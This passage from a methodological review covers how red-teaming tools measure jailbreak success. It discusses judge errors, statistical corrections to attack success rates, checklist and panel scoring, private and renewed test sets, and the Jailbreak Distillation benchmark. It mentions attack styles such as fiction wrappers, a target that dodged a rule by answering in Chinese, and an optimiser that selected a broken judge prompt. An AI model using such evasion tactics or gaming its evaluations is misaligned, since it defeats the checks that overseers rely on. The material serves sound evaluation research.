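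How much a held-out judge helps depends on which errors it shares with the judge used in the search. Suppose a search ends with 100 responses that its own judge accepts, of which 20 are real successes and 80 are errors. The held-out judge accepts 18 of the 20 successes. If it also accepts only 5% of the 80 errors, the measured ASR is 22%, close to the true 20%. But if 60 of the 80 errors contain something that misleads both judges, the held-out judge accepts those 60 and 5% of the other 20, and the measured ASR is 79%.

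A second judge from a different company can make the same errors as the first. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), language models sorted responses to attacks into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked 128 of one target model's 900 responses as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B marked none of those 128 as compliant, so a tester who checked one against the other would have seen them agree and missed all 128. Gemma 2 9B marked 5 as compliant and Qwen3 8B marked 42. These four small judges come from four companies, yet all of them called most of the responses they missed evasive, probably because many attacks wrapped the answer in fiction or history and the judging instructions described evasion partly as deflecting into fiction.

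Judges are much less likely to share some other errors. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy that judges apply and recorded which verdicts changed. For any two judges, when the rewording changed at least one verdict on a case, it changed both less than one time in five. A second judge is therefore more useful for catching errors caused by the policy's wording than errors caused by a style of response that misleads many models.

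### Human labels for successes and failures

People can find errors that all the judges share if they also read responses marked as failures. Suppose a judge marks 500 of 10,000 responses as successes. People label 100 random responses from each group and find that 80 of the marked successes and 2 of the marked failures are actually harmful. Scaling up gives 400 real successes among the 500 and 190 among the other 9,500, for an estimated ASR of 5.9% instead of the judge's 5.0%.

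*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision. Here that would give 4.0%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score. The paper acknowledges that this correction does not account for harmful responses that the judge misses.

However, the estimate of missed harm is imprecise. Finding two harmful responses in 100 is compatible with a true share of 0.5% to 7%, or about 50 to 670 missed successes. Most of the labelling budget should therefore go to the responses marked as failures, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

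Bin Safi's human labels came from a sample of this kind. After weighting, people labeled 27% and 28% of two target models' responses as compliant, while Gemini labeled 17% and 15% of the same samples as compliant. The reference judge probably missed many successes too. But the second sample had an effective size of only 33 independent responses, so the interval around the 28% estimate runs from about 13% to 44%. The sample is therefore better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

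### Correcting the ASR

With measured error rates, a tester can reverse the earlier formula, observed ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, where p is the true rate and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

p = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. System B in the earlier example had an observed ASR of 48%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. Its corrected ASR is (48 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 40%, which is the true rate.

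Correcting System B's 48% with the judge's rates on System A, 80% and 10%, gives 38/70, or 54%. The same rates correctly adjust System A's score to 50%. A tester who measured the judge only on A would still conclude that B is less safe, and the correction would have widened the false gap from 3 points to 4.

Fiedler shows that dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any such mismatch, especially when the judge is poor. In the biology comparison described earlier, correcting both models with shared error rates widened Gemma's false deficits from 12.7 and 11.5 points to 33.0 and 21.8. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but one judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

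Testers need to measure the judge's error rates for each combination of attack and target model, since both affect the style of the responses. Testing five attacks on four models, with 200 labels per combination, would require 4,000 labels. Lee and colleagues argue that the formula remains valid when the labelled responses differ from the new ones. This is true if only the share of real successes differs, but their argument assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new attack can change them.

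### Uncertainty in the error rates

An interval for the corrected ASR has to include uncertainty from the labelled sample as well as from the judged responses. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here q is the observed ASR on n responses that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the labelled sample.

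Suppose the judge marks 48% of 1,000 responses from System B as harmful, when the true rate is 40%. The usual interval around the judge's figure is 45% to 51%, which excludes the true rate. People then label another 200 randomly chosen responses and find 80 harmful and 120 harmless. Using these labels to correct for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 40%, with a margin of 8.4 points. Having the judge mark unlimited further responses would reduce the margin only to 7.2 points, because its error rates would still be estimated from the same 200 labels.

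The tester would do better to ignore the judge in this case, because the 200 human labels alone also give 40%, with a margin of 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the correction formula to beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses needs an accuracy of at least 85% if the true ASR is 50%, and about 96% if it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

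Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's ASR on the unlabelled responses and subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the labelled ones. If the judge marks 48% of the unlabelled responses and 50% of the labelled ones as successes, and people mark 41% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 48 − (50 − 41) = 39%. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

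estimate = human ASR + λ × (judge's ASR on unlabelled − judge's ASR on labelled)

With λ at 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the result is the original method. The best value depends on the judge's quality and the sample sizes. For System B, the published variance formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 8.4 |
| Human labels alone | 6.8 |
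| Prediction-powered inference | 6.3 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.56) | 5.3 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. It also proves that no method using the same yes-or-no data can improve on PPI++ in large samples.

This precision requires a random labelled sample from the responses being scored. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if real successes are more or less common in the labelled sample than elsewhere, but that this difference doesn't bias the correction formula. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a tester who labels new responses for every attack and target, while the correction formula suits one who has to reuse old labels and has evidence that the judge's error rates have not changed.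 Both methods can fail if the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

These methods estimate ASR per attempt. To apply them to ASR per behaviour, people have to decide whether any of a behaviour's attempts succeeded, which can mean reading dozens of responses for a single label.

### Scoring against a checklist

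More specific criteria can prevent some of the judge's errors. JADES, the most accurate of the six methods in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, uses weighted sub-questions. For each one, it finds the sentences in the response that address it and scores them on a five-level scale. It then adds up the weighted scores.

For onion soup, the sub-questions might be the ingredients (weight 0.3), the quantities (0.2) and the method (0.5). A story that names every ingredient, gives no quantities and is vague about the cooking might score 1, 0 and 0.25, for a weighted total of 0.3 + 0 + 0.125, or 0.425. In JADES, a score between 0.25 and 0.75 is a partial success, which becomes a success if the verdict is yes-or-no.

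On the 330 responses without refusals, the published percentages imply an attack success rate of 23% with JADES and 26% with JailbreakBench's single set of instructions, compared with 22% from the human labels. Both methods used the same language model, so the improvement came from the scoring procedure. However, JADES needs more processing per response, and a detailed but false answer can still score well. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of JADES that first checks claims against Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is unlikely to cover much of the specialist knowledge that matters most.

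In *GuidedBench*, people write the checklist in advance. Its 200 questions have an average of 4.3 scoring points each, which are things a useful answer must name or steps it must explain. Six safety experts reviewed the points. A judge checks all the points in one call, so it costs about as much to run as an ordinary prompted judge, and most of the expense is in writing the points.

The best of ten attacks scored about 30% on GuidedBench, although some had reported ASRs above 90% elsewhere. This drop doesn't show how many earlier successes were false, because GuidedBench defines ASR differently and uses different questions. Its ASR is the average share of scoring points that a response covers, so an attack that elicits 30% of the points on every question scores 30%, even if a yes-or-no judge would count every response as a success. GuidedBench also excludes questions that the models answer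 without an attack.

With the checklists, scores from three judge models varied at least 76% less than with the other scoring methods. Lower variance makes the choice of judge matter less, but it doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, because all three judges use the same list. If a response reaches the harmful goal in a way the checklist doesn't cover, every judge will score it too low. The checklist items also count equally, so naming an ingredient can earn as much as explaining the crucial step.

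### Checks by code

When an attack tries to make an agent take an action, such as sending an email or changing a setting, a program can check whether the action happened. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, combines fixed rules and verified consequences with a language model's judgment of meaning. It separately scores what the agent says, what it does and what results, so an agent that agrees to a harmful request but fails to carry it out scores differently from one that succeeds.

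Code checks take almost no compute and give the same result every time, but they check only what their programmers specified. One of GPT-Red's targets broke a rule against symbols by answering in Chinese. Errors can also come from the code that reads a judge's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions for rating software and kept the best version. One version replaced all the criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The scoring code filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating, which happened to be closer to the reference scores. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken version.

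A red-teaming tool that records unreadable verdicts as "failure" would lower its attack success rate (ASR). There can be many such verdicts. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash gave malformed output in 153 comparisons. With those comparisons excluded, rewording the policy changed 7.6% of the model's verdicts beyond ordinary noise. Counting them all as changed verdicts raises the figure to 26.6%.

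### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If they make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge. A majority vote of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges could have recognised at most 5 of Bin Safi's 128 compliant responses, although Qwen alone recognised 42.

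*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses a panel of three judges to confirm failures as the tool finds them. GPT-4o-mini decides when the judges disagree. The tool rewrites a prompt up to five times, stopping when the panel confirms a failure. It looks for mistakes in reasoning, following instructions and using tools, not for harmful responses. It found a confirmed failure for all 45 starting prompts.

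Pairs of judges agreed on 80–87% of responses, but Cohen's kappa was slightly below zero. Khandelwal attributes this to the rarity of passes, which leaves almost no room for agreement beyond chance. According to the published counts, one judge passed one response and the other two passed three each. With those counts, agreement could not be as low as 80% on 45 responses, but it would match the reported range exactly on the 30 prompts of an earlier pilot if no two judges passed the same response. In that case, every split was two to one in favour of failure, and a simple majority would have reached the same result as the fourth model.

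The failure rate is high partly because the tool keeps trying until the panel confirms a failure. The study has no human labels to show how many of the confirmed failures were real, so it doesn't establish that the panel was more accurate than a single judge.

Google recommends using several judges, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade-press report on Google's guidance for AI evaluation in general. Testers can give each judge a single criterion, so that good formatting cannot raise the score for accuracy, or run at least two different models and look for disagreement. Google also advises testers to run a judge repeatedly on the same output and to compare its judgments with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

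Repeated runs measure consistency but not accuracy, since a judge that always answers "failure" is perfectly consistent. Inconsistency may also matter less for an ASR than for single verdicts. In Bin Safi's data, three runs of Gemini disagreed on 12% of one model's responses, but the compliance rate moved by only 0.4 points between runs because the changes mostly cancelled out. Correcting for chance is sound, but AdversaBench shows how uninformative kappa can be when nearly all verdicts are the same. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, FPR and the difference between them for each system, with intervals. Unlike kappa, these figures don't depend on how common successes are.

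### Counting the labels

Some checks don't require humans to label the responses. Bin Safi proposes printing how often each judge uses each category. These counts immediately show that Llama 3.1 8B never used the category "compliant", a problem that is easy to miss because its agreement with Gemini on one model's 900 responses was 78%, which looks acceptable.

To apply the check, a tester runs several judges on the same responses and leaves out any that agree with a reference judge less often than a judge that always gave the same answer would. For each category, the tester then finds the second-highest number of responses that any judge put in it. If that count is at least 10% of the responses, the tester flags every judge whose count is no more than a third of it. On these 900 responses, the second-highest count for compliance was 164, so the cutoff was about 55. The check flagged Llama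 3.1 8B (0), Gemma 2 9B (8) and Qwen3 8B (51), but not Llama 3.3 70B (67).

The check requires extra judge runs unless the tester has already run several capable judges. It also gives no result when successes are rare. On another target model, no judge marked more than 8.6% of responses as compliant, so the check flagged nothing, even though the same three small judges detected only 2, 5 and 10 of 41 compliant responses. Success rates on well-defended models, where a missed success matters most, will often fall below the check's 10% minimum. The check also can't find an error that all the judges make, such as the undercounting that the human labels suggested.

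### Rewording the policy

Weng and colleagues test whether a judge responds to the meaning of its instructions or to their wording. The judge first grades the same record of an agent's actions three times under identical instructions, to measure how often its verdicts change by chance. It then grades the record under reworded instructions that three people have certified as equivalent, and under a strict and a lenient version. If the judge responds to meaning, the equivalent wording should change no more verdicts than chance does, and the lenient version should change many from "unsafe" to "safe".

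Rewording the policy while keeping its meaning changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond noise for four small commercial judges, and none for the larger GPT-5.6-sol. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts. Switching the policy from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. The judges therefore reacted much more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude from these results that judges react to both with "comparable strength".

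They also report that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent wording. That share includes noise, since it was 31% even for GPT-5.6-sol, whose verdicts changed no more often after rewording than on a plain rerun. Their overall score for each judge depends heavily on this share and on weights they chose, so the separate results are more informative.

The test takes eight judge calls per record to measure noise and sensitivity to rewording, plus human work to certify the wording. Its results apply only to the policy tested. Among the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second. A judge can also pass the test while being consistently wrong, because the test measures stability, not accuracy.

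### Tuning the judge and overfitting it

Testers can also revise a judge's instructions to reduce its biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges that chose between chatbot answers. The best combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per verdict, a fifteenth of Claude's price. Gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. The judges' largest bias was a preference for formatted text over plain prose. Soumik did not test whether the same strategies would reduce errors about harm.

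Tuning can also overfit the judge to the labelled examples. Wahi reports a judge prompt that matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge matched only 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning, or 41%. This result comes from rating code quality for software agents, not from red teaming.

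Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but part of it may come from a change in the labels rather than from overfitting. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories, and a language model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39.

Wahi also found that rewriting the criteria four times did not improve agreement on the 54 directories. Agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%, then rose to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score. Wahi treats this change of order as the one reliable gain, but agreement rose by only three directories from the original prompt, which could easily be chance.

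An overfitted judge also makes the statistical correction inaccurate if the tester measures the judge's error rates on the examples used to tune it. Suppose the observed ASR is 15% and the TPR is 90%. With a false positive rate of 5% on the tuning examples, the corrected ASR is about 12%. If the false positive rate on new responses is 10%, the true ASR is about 6%.

Developers can guard against overfitting the judge by splitting the labelled responses before tuning, revising the judge on one part, and measuring its error rates on the other after the last revision. All responses to the same behaviour should go into the same part, since near-copies in both parts would hide overfitting. Wahi's system for improving agents' prompts fixes this kind of split at the start and reveals only the overall score on the held-out part. In its largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases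 and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, so a held-out set of this size can reveal a large loss of accuracy but not a moderate one.

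## Ways to keep the test set separate and new

Even after correcting the judge, testers need requests that were not used to build the tool or the target model if they want to know whether a score carries over to other requests. They can hold requests back, keep them secret or keep replacing them.

### Splitting by intent

Splitting the data by intent keeps every wording of a request in the same set. This prevents the overlap that can occur in a random split, where near-copies in both the training and test sets can hide overfitting.

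Suppose a list has 40 requests, four wordings for each of ten soups. A tool learns a separate trick for every soup in its development half. It succeeds on 80% of requests for those soups, however worded, and on 30% of requests for other soups. The expected scores are:

| Split | Development ASR | Test ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Five soups in each half | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

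In the random split, about 89% of the test requests are rewordings of requests for the same soup in the development half, so the tricks work on them too. The tool overfits equally in both rows, but the overfitting is visible only in the split by intent.

Grouping requests by intent takes judgement. Software that compares wording may separate "How do I make onion soup?" from a caterer's question about using up two kilos of onions, and someone has to decide whether French onion soup is a separate intent. Five soups would also be far too few for a precise test score, however many wordings each had.

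Before opening the test half, the tester locks every setting that could be tuned, including the attack texts, the number of tries, the judge and its cutoff. The tester then runs the tool once on the test half and reports the scores for both halves and the gap between them, with uncertainty intervals. If the developers change the tool after seeing the result, those test requests become development data, and the next version needs new ones.

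### Private prompts

Secrecy keeps test prompts out of training data and stops developers from tuning on them directly. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, half for practice and half for official grading. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official ones confidential. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to look for overfitting.

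The practice and official sets are drawn at random from one pool rather than split by intent. Suppliers could write some prompts as variants of an original, as long as they were not essentially the same prompt. Related prompts can therefore appear in both sets, and a developer who tunes on the practice set may do better on the official set than on unrelated requests.

Using a private prompt can also expose it. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester normally has to send the prompts there in readable form. The developer may promise not to store them, but the tester has to trust that promise. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a technical alternative on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private AILuminate prompts. They ran the model on the prompts in a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the cloud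 operator cannot read it. Both sides first checked a signed record of the enclave's software. The design lets only agreed results leave the enclave, which then shuts down.

The protection works only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' independence. The protection is still a stronger safeguard than a promise not to keep logs.

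### What privacy costs

Keeping test prompts private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found the harmless requests on Chu and colleagues' list only because they could read it. A similar mistake on a private list could go unnoticed for years.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when a company both runs a private benchmark and sells services to the developers it ranks. They propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its prompts and scoring rules, and publishing its design, which covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this approach on the SAT, a US college admissions test with secret questions and published specifications and validity studies.

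AILuminate largely follows this pattern, but it also keeps secret which models make up its judge and how it combines their verdicts. A developer with a copy of the judge could use it as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. However, the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring judge error, which Ghosh and colleagues name as the largest source of error they have observed. Publishing the judge's true and false positive rates for each tested model would help without revealing the judge.

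MLCommons (2026) reports that 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the AILuminate report includes a questionnaire that appears to be an early version of BenchRisk, so AILuminate's developers probably knew many of the criteria in advance.

### What repeated tests reveal

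Scores leak information about the test set even if nobody sees the prompts. A developer can submit many versions and keep whichever scores best, which favors versions that scored well by chance. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published the top scorer.

AILuminate's online practice test may create a similar risk. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the practice test uses the private judge and a random subset of about half the full prompt set, and closely approximates the official test. Developers are not allowed to publish the results under MLCommons' name, but they can use them internally. With enough runs, a developer could adapt a model to the judge's errors without seeing the judge.

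A reusable holdout limits how much each query reveals about the hidden test set. The operator compares a tool's score on the hidden test set with its score on the development set. If the two are close, the operator confirms only that they agree. If they differ by more than a set margin, the operator gives the hidden score with random noise added. The operator gives a fixed number of these noisy scores, then retires the test set.

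A leaderboard can use a simpler rule and show a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the first variant of a tool scores 30% on 100 hidden behaviours, the margin is 10 points, and the developer submits 19 more variants that also have a true rate of 30%. The chance that at least one of them produces a new score is about one in three. With 400 behaviours, it is far below 1%. The drawback is that the rule would also hide a real improvement of 5 points.

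### Developers who specialise

A reusable holdout protects a particular list of tasks, but a developer can still learn which kinds of task the test contains and neglect the rest. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 analysis by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, models this as a game. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, a developer builds a model to maximise the expected score, and the evaluator then runs the test. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society, including tasks it does not know about.

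If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on any others. If it instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be in the set. The resulting loss to society has an upper limit:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π)

Here μ is how much each task matters, π is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test, and B is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if μ and π are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When scores run from 0 to 1, the formula allows a loss as large as the whole scale once the distance reaches 0.25. It is therefore more useful as evidence that developers' beliefs matter than as an estimate of how much secrecy would help.

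Repeated testing erodes the benefit. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and N tasks exist in all, the limit on the loss grows with

kt / (kt + N)

Using more tasks per round makes each score more precise but also lets the developer learn more about the test. Truong and colleagues propose repeatedly correcting which tasks the test covers, using incident reports and audits as a guide. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, the loss kept growing without corrections but rose and then fell with them. The simulations used mathematical models of developers, and real developers may adapt more slowly or have different beliefs.

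The result complicates the case for making a benchmark's design public, because developers who can see the hazard categories know which ones to work on even if every prompt is secret. It also implies that replacing old prompts with new ones of the same kind does not stop specialisation.

### Jailbreak Distillation

Writing thousands of new prompts by hand is slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate the work by turning the output of existing attack tools into a benchmark:

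1. They take HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours.
2. They run several published attacks on four small open models, called development models, and pool the resulting prompts.
3. A judge determines which of the development models each prompt works on.
4. A selection rule picks 500 prompts from the pool, and every model under test then receives the same 500.

This fixed set avoids the differences in set-up or computing budget that can affect the comparison when researchers run an attack tool separately on each model. The computationally intensive search also happens only once.

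Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by its effectiveness, separability and diversity. Effectiveness is the average ASR across models not used to select the prompts. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Diversity is measured by coverage, the share of behaviours with at least one prompt in the set, and versatility, the share of behaviours that the set elicits at least once, averaged over models.

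Three rules for selecting prompts were tested on ten held-out models. The first picks the prompts that work on the most development models. The second goes through the behaviours in turn, favouring prompts that work on models not yet broken for that behaviour. The combined rule picks the best prompt for each behaviour, then fills the remaining places with the strongest prompts overall. The table gives the results for single-turn attacks, in per cent.

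| Prompt set | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, unaltered | 18.4 | 75.6 | 18.4 | 100 |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing benchmark | 63.2 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 100 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95 |
| Strongest prompts | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Behaviour by behaviour | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100 |
| Combined rule | 80.3 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 100 |

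Choosing the strongest prompts raised the ASR but separated fewer models: 32 of the 45 model pairs, compared with 39 for a random choice and 34 for plain HarmBench. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. For ranking models, the behaviour-by-behaviour rule looks like the better choice here, although it had the lowest separability of any rule in their multi-turn version. None of these ASRs estimates how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because the procedure deliberately keeps prompts that work.

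In a wider test, the strongest prompts had an ASR above 60% on each of 13 held-out models, including OpenAI's o1. On ten of them, the ASR was higher than the average for the development models. But the 13 did not include the best-defended model from the main comparison, a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", which interrupt harmful output. In that comparison, its ASR was 7%, while the other nine models averaged about 90%. The prompts therefore transfer well between models with ordinary safety training but poorly to a model with this defence.

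A tester can renew the benchmark by rerunning the procedure with different random choices, or by adding new attacks and development models. Zhang and colleagues built a second set that shared no prompts with the first. Among the ten models, only 4 of the 45 pairs changed order between the two sets, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order.

### What a renewed set inherits

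Both sets come from the same 200 public behaviours, so this kind of renewal changes the wording of the requests but not their intent, unless the tester also supplies new behaviours. A model trained to refuse those 200 behaviours in many wordings could do well on every renewed set and still be vulnerable to other requests.

The models used to build the test set could also bias it. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by rebuilding the set without the Llama or Gemma development models. The ASRs of four held-out models from those families fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and only one changed rank, by one place. That is reassuring, though two of the four had ASRs near 94% and 97%, which left little room for a bias to raise them. All four drops are consistent with a small family bias, but using fewer development models also tends to weaken the prompts.

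The check covered the models the attacks targeted but not the models that wrote the prompts. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, helped write prompts for seven of the eight attacks, and nobody tested the effect of removing it. GPT-4o wrote some of the multi-turn prompts and was also one of the supposedly held-out models.

The judge is a greater concern because the same Llama 3.3 model chose the prompts and scored the final results, and Zhang and colleagues report no test with a different judge. Requiring a prompt to work on several models removes most random errors. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of harmless responses at random, it will make that error on all four development models' responses to the same prompt only once in 10,000 prompts.

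This filter does not remove the judge's systematic errors. For example, a pool of 10,000 prompts might contain 500 that really work on all four models and 500 that elicit harmless stories the judge always mistakes for success, while the rest fail. A random sample of 500 prompts would include about 25 of the misleading ones. The 500 strongest prompts, with ties broken at random, would include about 250. If held-out models respond with similar stories, the reported ASR will be 100% when the true ASR is about 50%.

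Good results on new models cannot rule this out while the same judge scores them, and renewing the test set would repeat the selection. Checking would require a held-out judge or human labels on responses to the selected prompts. The multi-turn judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 conversations. This is evidence against frequent errors in that version, but it does not measure errors on responses to the prompts that selection favours.

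### Comparing scores after a renewal

If last year's model had an ASR of 40% on the old list and this year's has 45% on the new one, the model may have become less safe or the list may have become harder. A fixed anchor set, which every model receives alongside the current list, helps to tell these apart. In this invented example, the tester also runs the old model on the new list:

| | Anchor set | New list |
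|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 40% | 50% |
| This year's model | 20% | 45% |

The old model does 10 points worse on the new list than on the anchor. The new model improves on the old one by 20 points on the anchor but only 5 on the new list. It may have overfitted to the anchor, or its training may have helped less against the attacks in the new list. Either way, testing only on the anchor would exaggerate the progress.

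An anchor, the set of prompts kept the same across versions of a test, has to stay private. Even then it becomes less useful over time, so testers should use it sparingly. The judge also has to stay the same across versions. If it changes, testers can use the new judge to rescore stored responses from older models. Running older models on new prompts is harder because companies withdraw them. Open models are more useful here because testers can keep copies.

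AILuminate uses models instead of prompts as its point of comparison. Its reference score is the worse of the scores from the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Most grades depend on a model's rate of unsafe responses divided by the reference rate. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", one from 1.5 to 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor".

The reference changes as open models improve. A model with 2% unsafe responses is "Good" when the reference is also 2%, but becomes "Fair" when the reference falls to 1%, even though its behaviour has not changed. The grades therefore compare a model with its contemporaries and do not track changes in safety over time. MLCommons requires developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

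Ghosh and colleagues expect the ratio to cancel much of the judge's bias, since the bias affects the reference too. False positives do not cancel. Suppose the true rates are 4% for a model and 1% for the reference, and the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 3% of safe ones. The observed rates are 6.9% and 4.0%, so the ratio is 1.7 instead of 4, and the model gets "Fair" instead of "Poor".

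Under its 2026 plan, MLCommons would replace prompts when their measured performance declines, for instance when they no longer distinguish between models, and then rebalance the set across hazard categories, difficulty and language. The plan draws on item response theory, a statistical method used in many school and medical exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability. Exam boards repeat some questions across versions of an exam to put the scores from those versions on a common scale.

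A common scale is harder to justify for attacks. The simplest versions of the theory assume that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. But in a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one AI system were often less effective on others. A new list of attacks could therefore match the old one in average difficulty and still favour different models.
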